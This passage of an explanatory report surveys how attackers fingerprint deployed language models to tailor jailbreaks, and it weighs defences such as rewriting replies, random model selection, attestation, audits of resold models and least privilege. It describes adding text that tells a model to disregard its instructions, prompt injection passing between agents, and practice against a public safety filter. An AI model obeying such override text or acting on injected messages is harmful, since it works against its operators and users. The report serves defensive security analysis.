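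AdaptPrint got past the off-topic filter because it writes its questions to suit the service. A further check for unsafe content flagged about 1% of the replies to its questions, mostly from medical and fitness services. Li and colleagues conclude that AdaptPrint resists common defences, but these results only show that its questions and the replies get past the filters. Those filters were not designed to disguise the model, and the researchers didn't test AdaptPrint on replies that another model had replaced or rewritten.

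### Rewriting replies with a second model

Kurian and colleagues tested a defence that instructs a second model to rewrite every reply, removing identifying features and keeping the meaning. They used the nine small models from their attack experiments. Each time they ran LLMmap on one model, they picked one of the other eight at random to rewrite its replies. The defence reduced LLMmap's accuracy from at least 90% for every model to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model.

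LLMmap's average accuracy depended heavily on the rewriter's instructions, ranging from 24.4% with the best of the seven versions tested to 47.4% with the worst. The researchers also measured how much of the meaning survived, using the cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and rewritten replies. A score of 1 means that the embedding model detects no difference in meaning. All seven versions scored between 0.944 and 0.968, and the one that hid the model best scored 0.956. Two versions tied for the highest similarity, but LLMmap identified the right model 31.1% of the time with one and 47.4% with the other. Better instructions can therefore make a model harder to identify without lowering the similarity score.

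A high score is limited evidence of quality, though. Embeddings capture the general meaning of a text, so a rewritten reply could score well even if it contained a wrong date or dose. The rewriter's most detailed instructions were to replace identifying details with plausible but misleading ones, which could be dangerous in a medical service. Kurian and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten answers were still correct. They acknowledge that the original wording is often lost, which may not matter in casual conversation but could spoil quotations, code or data that other software has to read.

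Rewriting also makes a service slower and more expensive, because two models have to process every reply. The researchers tried adding a third model to judge the rewritten text, but it took much longer, scored inconsistently and added little to the similarity measure. They suggest a small, specialised model might be enough for the rewriting. The rewriter could also be a new target for prompt injection, since its instructions included the user's question.

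Rewriting could replace the original model's traces with the rewriter's. With the best instructions, LLMmap identified the rewriter in 17.2% of runs. Random guessing would have picked the rewriter about 11% of the time if LLMmap was choosing among the nine models, so the rewriter seems to leave only a faint trace. LLMmap still identified the original model more often, in 24.4% of runs, possibly because the instructions called for only light changes and some of the original's style remained. More extensive rewriting might hide the model better but would risk changing the meaning more.

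These tests probably make rewriting look more effective than it would be against an attacker who expected it. Kurian and colleagues report no test in which LLMmap was trained on rewritten replies. Such an attacker could pass each candidate model's replies through several rewriters and train LLMmap on the results, much as its developers trained it on many system prompts.

Rewriting also seems to have worked less well against the three questions that Kurian and colleagues selected with reinforcement learning. The classifier trained on those questions misidentified each model 5 to 15 times, so if the researchers again made 20 attempts per model, it was still right 25% to 75% of the time.

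Even an attacker with the ordinary version of LLMmap could get a clue to the model's identity by running it repeatedly. Kurian and colleagues warn that one model may appear in the results more often than the others. Suppose LLMmap names the true model in 24.4% of runs and divides its mistakes evenly among the other eight. In 50 runs, it would name the true model about 12 times and each of the others about 5 times. Real mistakes are probably less even, so the tool might keep naming the same wrong model. At eight questions per run, the attacker would also have to send 400 requests, which the operator could notice or limit.

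### False names and random personas

An operator can easily give a model a false name by adding a sentence to the system prompt. This can mislead an attacker who only asks the model what it is, but it has little effect on a fingerprinting tool, which can work even if the answer is false.

Attackers can also try to make the model ignore the false name. Pasquini and colleagues added text to LLMmap's questions telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, which raised accuracy by 4% in one example. The technique helped most with questions about the model's name or maker, which are especially sensitive to the system prompt, and did little for harmful requests.

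A more elaborate system prompt can give the model a persona with its own tone, subject and style of answer. An operator could write several personas and pick one at random for each session. This would probably help little, judging by tests of fingerprinting tools under many system prompts. LLMmap's 95.3% accuracy is already an average over system prompts that it hadn't encountered in training.

AdaptPrint's 80.6% accuracy is likewise an average over 18 system prompts, so it should still identify the model about 80% of the time if an operator drew one of those prompts at random for each session. No single prompt hid the models well either, since AdaptPrint identified at least 8 of the 12 target models under every prompt.

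Long, detailed instructions may still hide a model from a less adaptable tool, as LLMmap's score of 36.6% in Li and colleagues' test suggests. But an attacker who collected records under many system prompts could probably partly overcome this defence.

Drawing a new persona for every request, rather than every session, might even help the attacker. A fixed system prompt influences every reply in the same way, but the effects of changing prompts should partly cancel out, leaving the model's own habits easier to see. No experiment described here tested this. It would also confuse users, because the assistant's character would change from one answer to the next.

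Operators can also vary the settings that control how random the replies are, but this seems to offer little protection. AdaptPrint performed about equally well across six combinations of these settings.

### Disguising encrypted traffic

An observer on the network can't read a model's replies but can measure its traffic, so false names and personas don't directly hide the model. But changing what a model writes can also change its traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues tested two such changes on a classifier that identified the model 93.2% of the time under usual conditions.

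When the researchers put extra instructions before and after each prompt, accuracy fell to 69.5%. They call this prompt reformulation and borrowed it from LLMmap, whose developers had used similar additions to make models ignore their system prompts. Because the technique does more than reword the prompt, the result doesn't show how well a simple paraphrase would work. An application could add such instructions automatically before passing a user's prompt to the model, although they might also change the answer.

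The other change was to the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. Accuracy was 75.0% at a temperature of 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5. It didn't rise or fall steadily with temperature, so an operator can't assume that more randomness would hide the model better.

Even the lowest of these figures is far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten models. The observer had also learned from traffic under a fixed configuration, so training on a wider range of prompts and temperatures would probably recover some of the lost accuracy, but the researchers didn't test this.

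A service could also disguise its traffic by padding packets to hide their true sizes, sending text in larger batches, adding dummy packets or varying the delays between packets. These methods use extra bandwidth or make users wait longer. Pouryousef and colleagues discuss them but didn't test them.

Hiding a single property of the traffic would probably not be enough. Removing all burst statistics, the most informative group, lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 95.7% to 86.3%. Removing the statistics on packet size or timing made almost no difference. Padding or batching real traffic would differ from this test because it would change several properties at once. Still, the results show that an observer can get much of the same information from different measurements.

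### Drawing the model at random

An operator can also make a model's identity less useful to attackers by changing which model answers. An attacker may then know which models the service uses but not which one will handle the next request. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes random selection among several models as a form of *moving target defence*, which keeps changing the system so that attackers can't rely on a particular weakness.

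A simple game shows how much this could help. Suppose a service uses two models, A and B, and the attacker has one attack tailored to A, one tailored to B, and one generic attack. The table below gives illustrative success rates.

| Attack | If A answers | If B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored to A | 60% | 10% |
| Tailored to B | 10% | 60% |
| Generic | 40% | 40% |

An attacker who knows which model will answer can choose the right tailored attack and succeed 60% of the time. If the operator draws each model with equal probability, either tailored attack succeeds with probability

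0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

The draw lowers the attacker's success rate from 60% to 40%. The rate would fall to 35% if only the tailored attacks existed, but the attacker can switch to the generic attack, which succeeds 40% of the time whichever model answers.

Adding models makes tailored attacks weaker. If the operator draws from n equally likely models, and a tailored attack succeeds with probability t on the right model and w on any other, its overall success rate is

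w + (t − w) / n

With the same success rates as before, this gives about 27% for three models and 20% for five. But the generic attack still succeeds 40% of the time, so adding models beyond the first two gives no further protection in this example.

The draw can also be uneven. As long as the operator uses A for 40% to 60% of requests, neither tailored attack succeeds more often than the generic one, so the operator could send up to 60% of requests to the cheaper model without helping the attacker.

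Random selection helps much less if attacks transfer well between models. Wu and colleagues reported average success rates of 61.0% when an attack was used on the model it was tailored to and 56.4% when it was used on a different one. At those rates, choosing between two models with equal probability would lower the success rate of an attack tailored to one of them only to 58.7%.

A random draw can also make a service less safe if one model is much weaker than the other. Suppose the attack tailored to B succeeds on B only 30% of the time, the other tailored rates stay the same and there is no generic attack. An operator who always used B would limit the attacker to 30%. With an even draw, the attack tailored to A would succeed 35% of the time. The operator would do best to use A for two sevenths of requests, which would limit both attacks to about 24%. To find the right proportions, an operator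 has to know how vulnerable each model is.

### Repeated attempts and draws that last a session

The benefit of a random draw shrinks when the attacker can try again. Suppose that the operator draws a new model for every request and that attempts are independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

The table below uses the rates from the first version of the game. It compares an attacker who knows the model and uses the attack tailored to it with one who faces a randomly drawn model and uses the generic attack.

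| Attempts | Known model | Random draw | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 |
| 2 | 84.0% | 64.0% | 20.0 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 78.4% | 15.2 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 92.2% | 6.8 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.6 |

Choosing a model at random for each request can help an attacker who tries repeatedly. Suppose an attack always works on model A and never on model B. A service that always uses B is safe from it, however often the attacker tries. If the service instead chooses between A and B with equal probability, an attacker who tries five times has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. When one success is enough, for example to extract a password, the service may be little safer than its weakest model. An operator who chooses models at random therefore also needs to limit the number of attempts.

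An operator may prefer to keep the same model for a whole session so that its answers are consistent. The attacker can then use the first few requests to identify the model before choosing an attack. In the original game, with LLMmap's 95.3% accuracy, the attacker would succeed about 58% of the time, so the draw would lower the success rate by only about 2 percentage points. With AdaptPrint's 80.6% accuracy, the success rate would be about 50%. Both tools would probably be more accurate here than in their developers' tests, because they would have only two candidates. An attacker whose attack works well on only one of the models could also keep opening new sessions until that model answered.

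Picking a model at random for each request makes identification much harder. If an attacker sends LLMmap's eight questions to a service that picks between two models with equal probability, the chance that the same model answers all eight is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128, so the classifier would nearly always receive a mixture of replies from both.

AdaptPrint is less exposed to switching between models because it sends only two consecutive questions for each initial question it tries. Li and colleagues expect a service that chooses models by subject to send both questions to the same model, since the second continues the first. If the service instead chose randomly between two models with equal odds, different models would answer the two questions half the time. The researchers left tests of switching to future work.

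An attacker might still work out which models are in the pool, since a single reply can contain enough evidence for a reasonable guess. This wouldn't reveal which model will answer the next request. But if the attacker could combine both tailored attacks in one input without weakening either, drawing a model at random would give no protection.

### What a random draw would cost

Two of the experiments described here come close to testing a service that picks its main model at random. Pasquini and colleagues used a randomly chosen model to replace revealing replies, and Kurian and colleagues used one to rewrite replies. Both show that using other models can confuse a fingerprinting tool. But in each case, one main model still answered the questions, and the researchers measured whether it could be identified rather than whether attacks succeeded. These experiments therefore don't show how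 a service would perform if its main model changed at random.

The quality of such a service would normally be an average of its models' quality. If A completes 90% of users' tasks correctly and B completes 80%, a service that picks each at random half the time would complete 85%. All users would get worse results than from A alone, although only a few might be attackers. The operator could reduce this loss in quality by choosing equally capable models, but closely related models may share weaknesses, and then random selection would give little protection.

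Choosing a model at random takes almost no time, but the operator has to keep every model ready to answer, and some will be slower than others. Changing models during a conversation can cause a further delay, because the new model has to process everything written so far, while the previous model could have reused some of its earlier work.

Consistency may be the hardest problem. One model might contradict another's earlier answer, or use a format that the application's software can't read. In an agent, one model might have to finish a plan that another began and would have carried out differently. The operator would also have to test every change to the system prompt on all the models. These problems matter least for services that handle separate requests, such as translating one document at a time, so picking a model at random for each request would suit them best.

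## Disclosing identity and designing for attackers who know it

An operator can also publish which model it uses and build the service so that knowing the model gives an attacker little advantage. It can do either of these without the other.

### The case for disclosure

When an agent causes harm, the injured party needs to know who runs it, and investigators need to know which model it used. If a negotiating agent gives away its owner's price limit, an investigator who knows the model release can test whether that release tends to do this and warn others who use it. Many companies couldn't supply this information. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. A log of actions taken with a shared key doesn't show which agent acted.

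Disclosure also benefits customers. Li and colleagues note that knowing which model a service uses lets users judge the service's abilities and whether its price is fair. A company that buys a writing agent from one vendor and a reviewing agent from another needs to know both models to avoid buying two agents with the same weaknesses. Models also sometimes explain problems better when they know which model will solve them.

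A more general argument from security specialists goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and a designer who counts on secrecy may leave weaknesses in place. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, apply Kerckhoffs's principle to tests of a model's identity. They argue that a credible test has to be public, so its designer must assume that a dishonest provider knows how it works.

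### The case for concealment

Kerckhoffs's principle is a reason not to rely on secrecy, but it doesn't require anyone to publish a design. It also applies imperfectly to language models, which have no equivalent of a cipher's key. A cipher's owner can safely publish the rest of the design because the key can be kept secret and replaced if it leaks. A language model's weaknesses remain after its identity is public.

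Hiding a model's name can therefore still reduce an attacker's chance of success, though by less if the attacker has a tool that can identify the model. At the illustrative success rates used earlier for tailored and generic attacks, an attacker who can read the name succeeds 40% of the time. If the operator hides the name, an attacker with a tool as accurate as AdaptPrint succeeds about 34% of the time. An attacker without such a tool does best with the generic attack, which succeeds 20% of the time.

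Timing also favours concealment. When someone publishes a new weakness in a model, attackers can search public declarations for every service that runs it. They need only one working input, while the operator has to test and install a different model or new protections. Customers can use the same declarations to learn that they are at risk, but most will probably check later than attackers do. Li and colleagues add a commercial reason: an operator can change its model more freely if it hasn't named it.

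Most benefits of disclosure don't require telling everyone. An operator can record the exact version for each request, tell paying customers under contract, and give the records to an investigator after an incident. Attackers can become customers, but they would have to investigate services one by one instead of reading a public list.

### Proving who is responsible without naming the model

An agent has several identities, and proving one does not prove the others. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four, and the table below lists each with an example of how an operator might document it.

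| Identity | What it refers to | Example of a document |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights | A hash (a short code computed from the weights) |
| Agent | A model with particular instructions and tools | A description published by the operator |
| Workload | One running copy of the software | A certificate that expires quickly |
| Delegated | What a person or company allows the agent to do | An access token listing permitted actions |

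Only the hash identifies the model. The other documents can stay the same when an operator replaces Llama with GPT, because they concern the agent's configuration, the running software or the agent's permission to act. In the manufacturer example, the supplier could therefore verify that an agent acts for the manufacturer, and hold the manufacturer to what the agent agrees to, without learning which model wrote the messages.

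Agents already exchange descriptions of this kind under *Agent2Agent* (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs. An A2A agent publishes an *Agent Card*, a file at a standard web address that other agents can read. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include the agent's name, description, version, skills and connection details. It can also name the organisation that provides the agent. Google Cloud's field list has no entry for the underlying model, and its version field refers to the agent. The omission fits the protocol's design, since the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without revealing their internal plans or tools.

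Version 1.0 of the protocol, released in March 2026, added a standard way to verify a card's signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed the card and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the description is true. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, warns that a card doesn't grant access either, so operators still have to check credentials and decide which agents to admit. Many organisations also get the basic format wrong. In August 2026, API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found that of 65 organisations that published a card, only ten had one that standard-compliant software could read.

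Signed web requests serve a similar purpose on websites. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public one. Another agent can copy a browser label, but it can't produce the signature without the private key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the method for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In September 2026 it was still a working-group draft. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), lets the operator add its identity, the agent's purpose and how many requests to expect.

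A website can use such a signature to block one operator's agents or to complain to the right company. The signature doesn't reveal the model, but a hostile website can still use it for cloaking. It also can't show that the agent is behaving as its operator intended, since an agent hijacked by a prompt injection signs its requests with the same key.

### What hardware can prove about the model

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. *Remote attestation* addresses this by providing evidence of what software a machine has loaded. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. Attestation has three steps.

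1. As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it. Changing any part of the software changes the hash.
2. The hardware signs a report containing the hash, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The other party checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

If the hash covers the model's weights as well as the program that runs them, the report can show which model is answering. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on how well the protected area works, on an up-to-date list of approved hashes and on trust in the hardware maker. The other party therefore has to trust the hardware maker instead of the operator.

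For an open-weight model, the hash also reveals the model's name, because anyone can download the weights and compute the same hash. An operator who wants to prove that it runs an approved model without saying which one would need an intermediary to check the hash and pass on only the result. The IETF published a general architecture for attestation in 2023 and a standard format for the evidence in 2025. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), the formats for passing on the result of such a check were still drafts in May 2026.

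An operator can also attest part of a system and keep the rest private. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used attestation to prove that an agent's reply had passed through a particular public safety filter. Users could verify this without seeing the agent's instructions. In simulated attacks, the check caught every altered filter, attestation report and reply. But the agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran on OpenAI's computers, outside the protected area. Attestation could therefore show how the agent's program contacted OpenAI, but not which model OpenAI ran.

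The proof also doesn't show that the reply is safe. The filter Jin and colleagues used to detect harmful content caught 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. Its code is public, so a developer can practise getting past it.

The overhead of attestation depends on what runs in the protected area. Jin and colleagues' agent took 25% to 38% longer to write its replies, and needed a computer that cost about 18 times as much per hour as an ordinary one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model in a protected area on a graphics processor. With 64 requests at once, the wait for the first word grew by about 16%, but total output fell by less than 3%. Overhead alone is therefore unlikely to stop a large provider from adopting attestation. The provider also has to agree to it, and outsiders must be able to inspect the software and know the correct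 hash of the weights.

### Checking that a service runs the model it sells

Without attestation, customers can check which model a service uses only by testing its replies. They have some reason to check, since a provider can save money by advertising an expensive model and answering with a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often where the official service isn't available. It found 17 of them in use across 187 research papers.

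The researchers ran LLMmap on 24 models sold by three of these services. For 11 of them (45.8%), it identified a different model from the one advertised. In a trial on services the researchers set up, LLMmap was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so ordinary error is unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches.

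Only some of the mismatches suggest fraud. Two services sold products as GPT-5 with replies that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model that a cheating provider might substitute to save money. But one product sold as GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. Those substitutions would normally cost the seller more, so LLMmap may have confused closely related models.

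A product can also pass the test and still perform badly. LLMmap identified all three shadow services as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but each answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with about 84% for the model through Google's own service. The researchers couldn't establish why, and reporting the lower figure as Gemini's would have been wrong whatever the cause.

Subtler substitutions are harder to catch. Cai and colleagues tested classifiers on *quantised* models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. The classifiers could tell these from the originals only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. A provider can also use the cheap model for only some requests, or recognise well-known test questions and send those to the real model. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no method based on software alone could reliably catch a determined provider.

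*API-TAIL* (2026), published in October, makes progress on providers that substitute only some replies. The auditor needs its own copy of the advertised model, which it uses to measure how surprising each piece of a reply is. If s is the surprise at one piece (the negative logarithm of its probability), H the average surprise the model would expect there and σ² the variance, the score for a whole reply is

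z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

where the sums run over all the pieces. Replies from the advertised model should score near zero, while another model's replies will often score higher. Honest providers complicate this by using different temperatures and hidden instructions, which tend to shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore first finds the temperature that brings the total score closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It flags the service if there are more of these than honest settings would normally produce.

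On 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, the method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. They then simulated cheating by mixing real replies from cheaper models with replies from the advertised one. In 13 of 16 tests with 200 requests and one reply in ten replaced, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. In one test, it never detected an earlier release of the same Qwen model. An audit cost less than 16 cents in service charges, but outsiders can't run it on GPT or Claude because the weights are private. The method also accepts some quantised versions as honest, so it doesn't solve the problem on which Cai and colleagues' classifiers failed.

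A less demanding check needs no copy of the model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models simple questions with one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100, and used the pattern of answers as a fingerprint. At the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections were equally common, each occurred 7.3% of the time. With only about a hundred questions, the rate was below 11%.

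These error rates apply only if the provider hasn't prepared for the test. Zhang, Li and Wang found that providers can train a weaker model to pass such checks. Audits can therefore expose careless or opportunistic substitution, but ruling out substitution by a determined provider requires attestation.

### What the law requires

Laws on disclosure mostly concern whether people know that they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which Otsuka and colleagues say applies from August 2026, requires providers to make this clear unless it is obvious. It doesn't require them to name the model or to tell other agents that they are dealing with an AI.

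China goes further. It requires labels on AI-generated content, and its internet regulator, in notices on registered AI services, also tells operators of public applications to display the name and registration number of the model they use. The United States has no federal law on AI identity, and Japan's AI Promotion Act imposes no binding duties.

Otsuka and colleagues also found no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents. A signed request can therefore show whose agent caused a loss without settling who has to pay for it.

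### Limiting what an agent can reach

The most dependable protection against an attacker who knows the model is to give each agent only the access its current task needs, a principle called *least privilege*. For example, when the manufacturer's agent talks to one supplier, its database account could return only that supplier's prices. A tailored attack might still persuade the model to try to reveal another supplier's prices, but the model wouldn't have them.

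Access has to be limited along the whole chain of agents. Yang and colleagues describe attacks in which hostile text passes through several honest agents before reaching one with a powerful tool. Otsuka and colleagues therefore recommend that each agent pass on no more authority than it received, preferably less. OAuth, the standard many services use to grant access, handles a single handover of authority well, but no widely used standard verifies a longer chain.

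The argument for least privilege is mainly logical, since an agent can't leak data it never receives. Neither survey measures how much harm least privilege prevents in practice. It also can't protect information the agent needs for its task. For example, a negotiating agent that has to know its owner's price limit can still reveal it.

### Treating other agents' messages as untrusted

An agent should treat a message from another agent as information to check, not as an instruction to follow. This applies even if the message has a trusted partner's valid signature, because the partner's agent may have copied a prompt injection from a web page. Yang and colleagues warn that a summary or translation can also remove evidence of a claim's source. Software can record the source alongside the text and require separate permission before an agent pays money, deletes files or sends confidential data.

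Some experimental evidence supports independent checks. In Ma and colleagues' simulated companies, one such check kept a false claim out of the official report, though the test used one model and one kind of false claim. The 54% detection rate in Jin and colleagues' test suggests that a filter that uses another model to judge whether a message is safe gives weaker protection. A rule in ordinary software that blocks payments above a fixed sum doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

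### Choosing different reviewers

A reviewer from a different model family than the writer is less likely to share the writer's mistakes or favour its text, though both problems can still occur. The evidence for using such a reviewer is therefore moderate, and the operator should test whether the reviewers make different errors.

The operator also has to know which models it is buying, and product names may not be a reliable guide. At one of the shadow services that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested, the products sold as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both matched GPT-5. A customer using one to check the other might have been using the same model for both.

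Operators can disclose a model's identity to people without disclosing it to other models. Choi and colleagues recommend hiding models' identities during evaluations, because a writer model that knows which model is judging it can tailor its output to that judge's preferences. For example, an operator can tell customers which judge it chose but leave the judge's name out of the writer's instructions.

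### Testing with the name given to the attacker

An operator can measure how much its safety depends on secrecy by running the same attacks twice, once with testers who know the exact model and can practise on a copy of it, and once with testers who know only what an outsider could see. The difference in success rates is the protection that concealment provides. If the difference is large, the operator has weaknesses to repair before the name leaks. Publishing the name adds little risk if the difference is small.

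Tests would understate the danger if testers knew only the target model's name. Knowing the name alone did not clearly help in Choi and colleagues' jailbreak test, but the automated attacks that Tan and colleagues studied worked better after practice on the published model from which the target was derived.

Such a comparison also needs many attempts. If knowing the model's identity raises an attack's success rate from 20% to 30%, the operator would need about 290 independent attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 in each, the operator would miss the difference more often than not and might wrongly conclude that disclosure is harmless.
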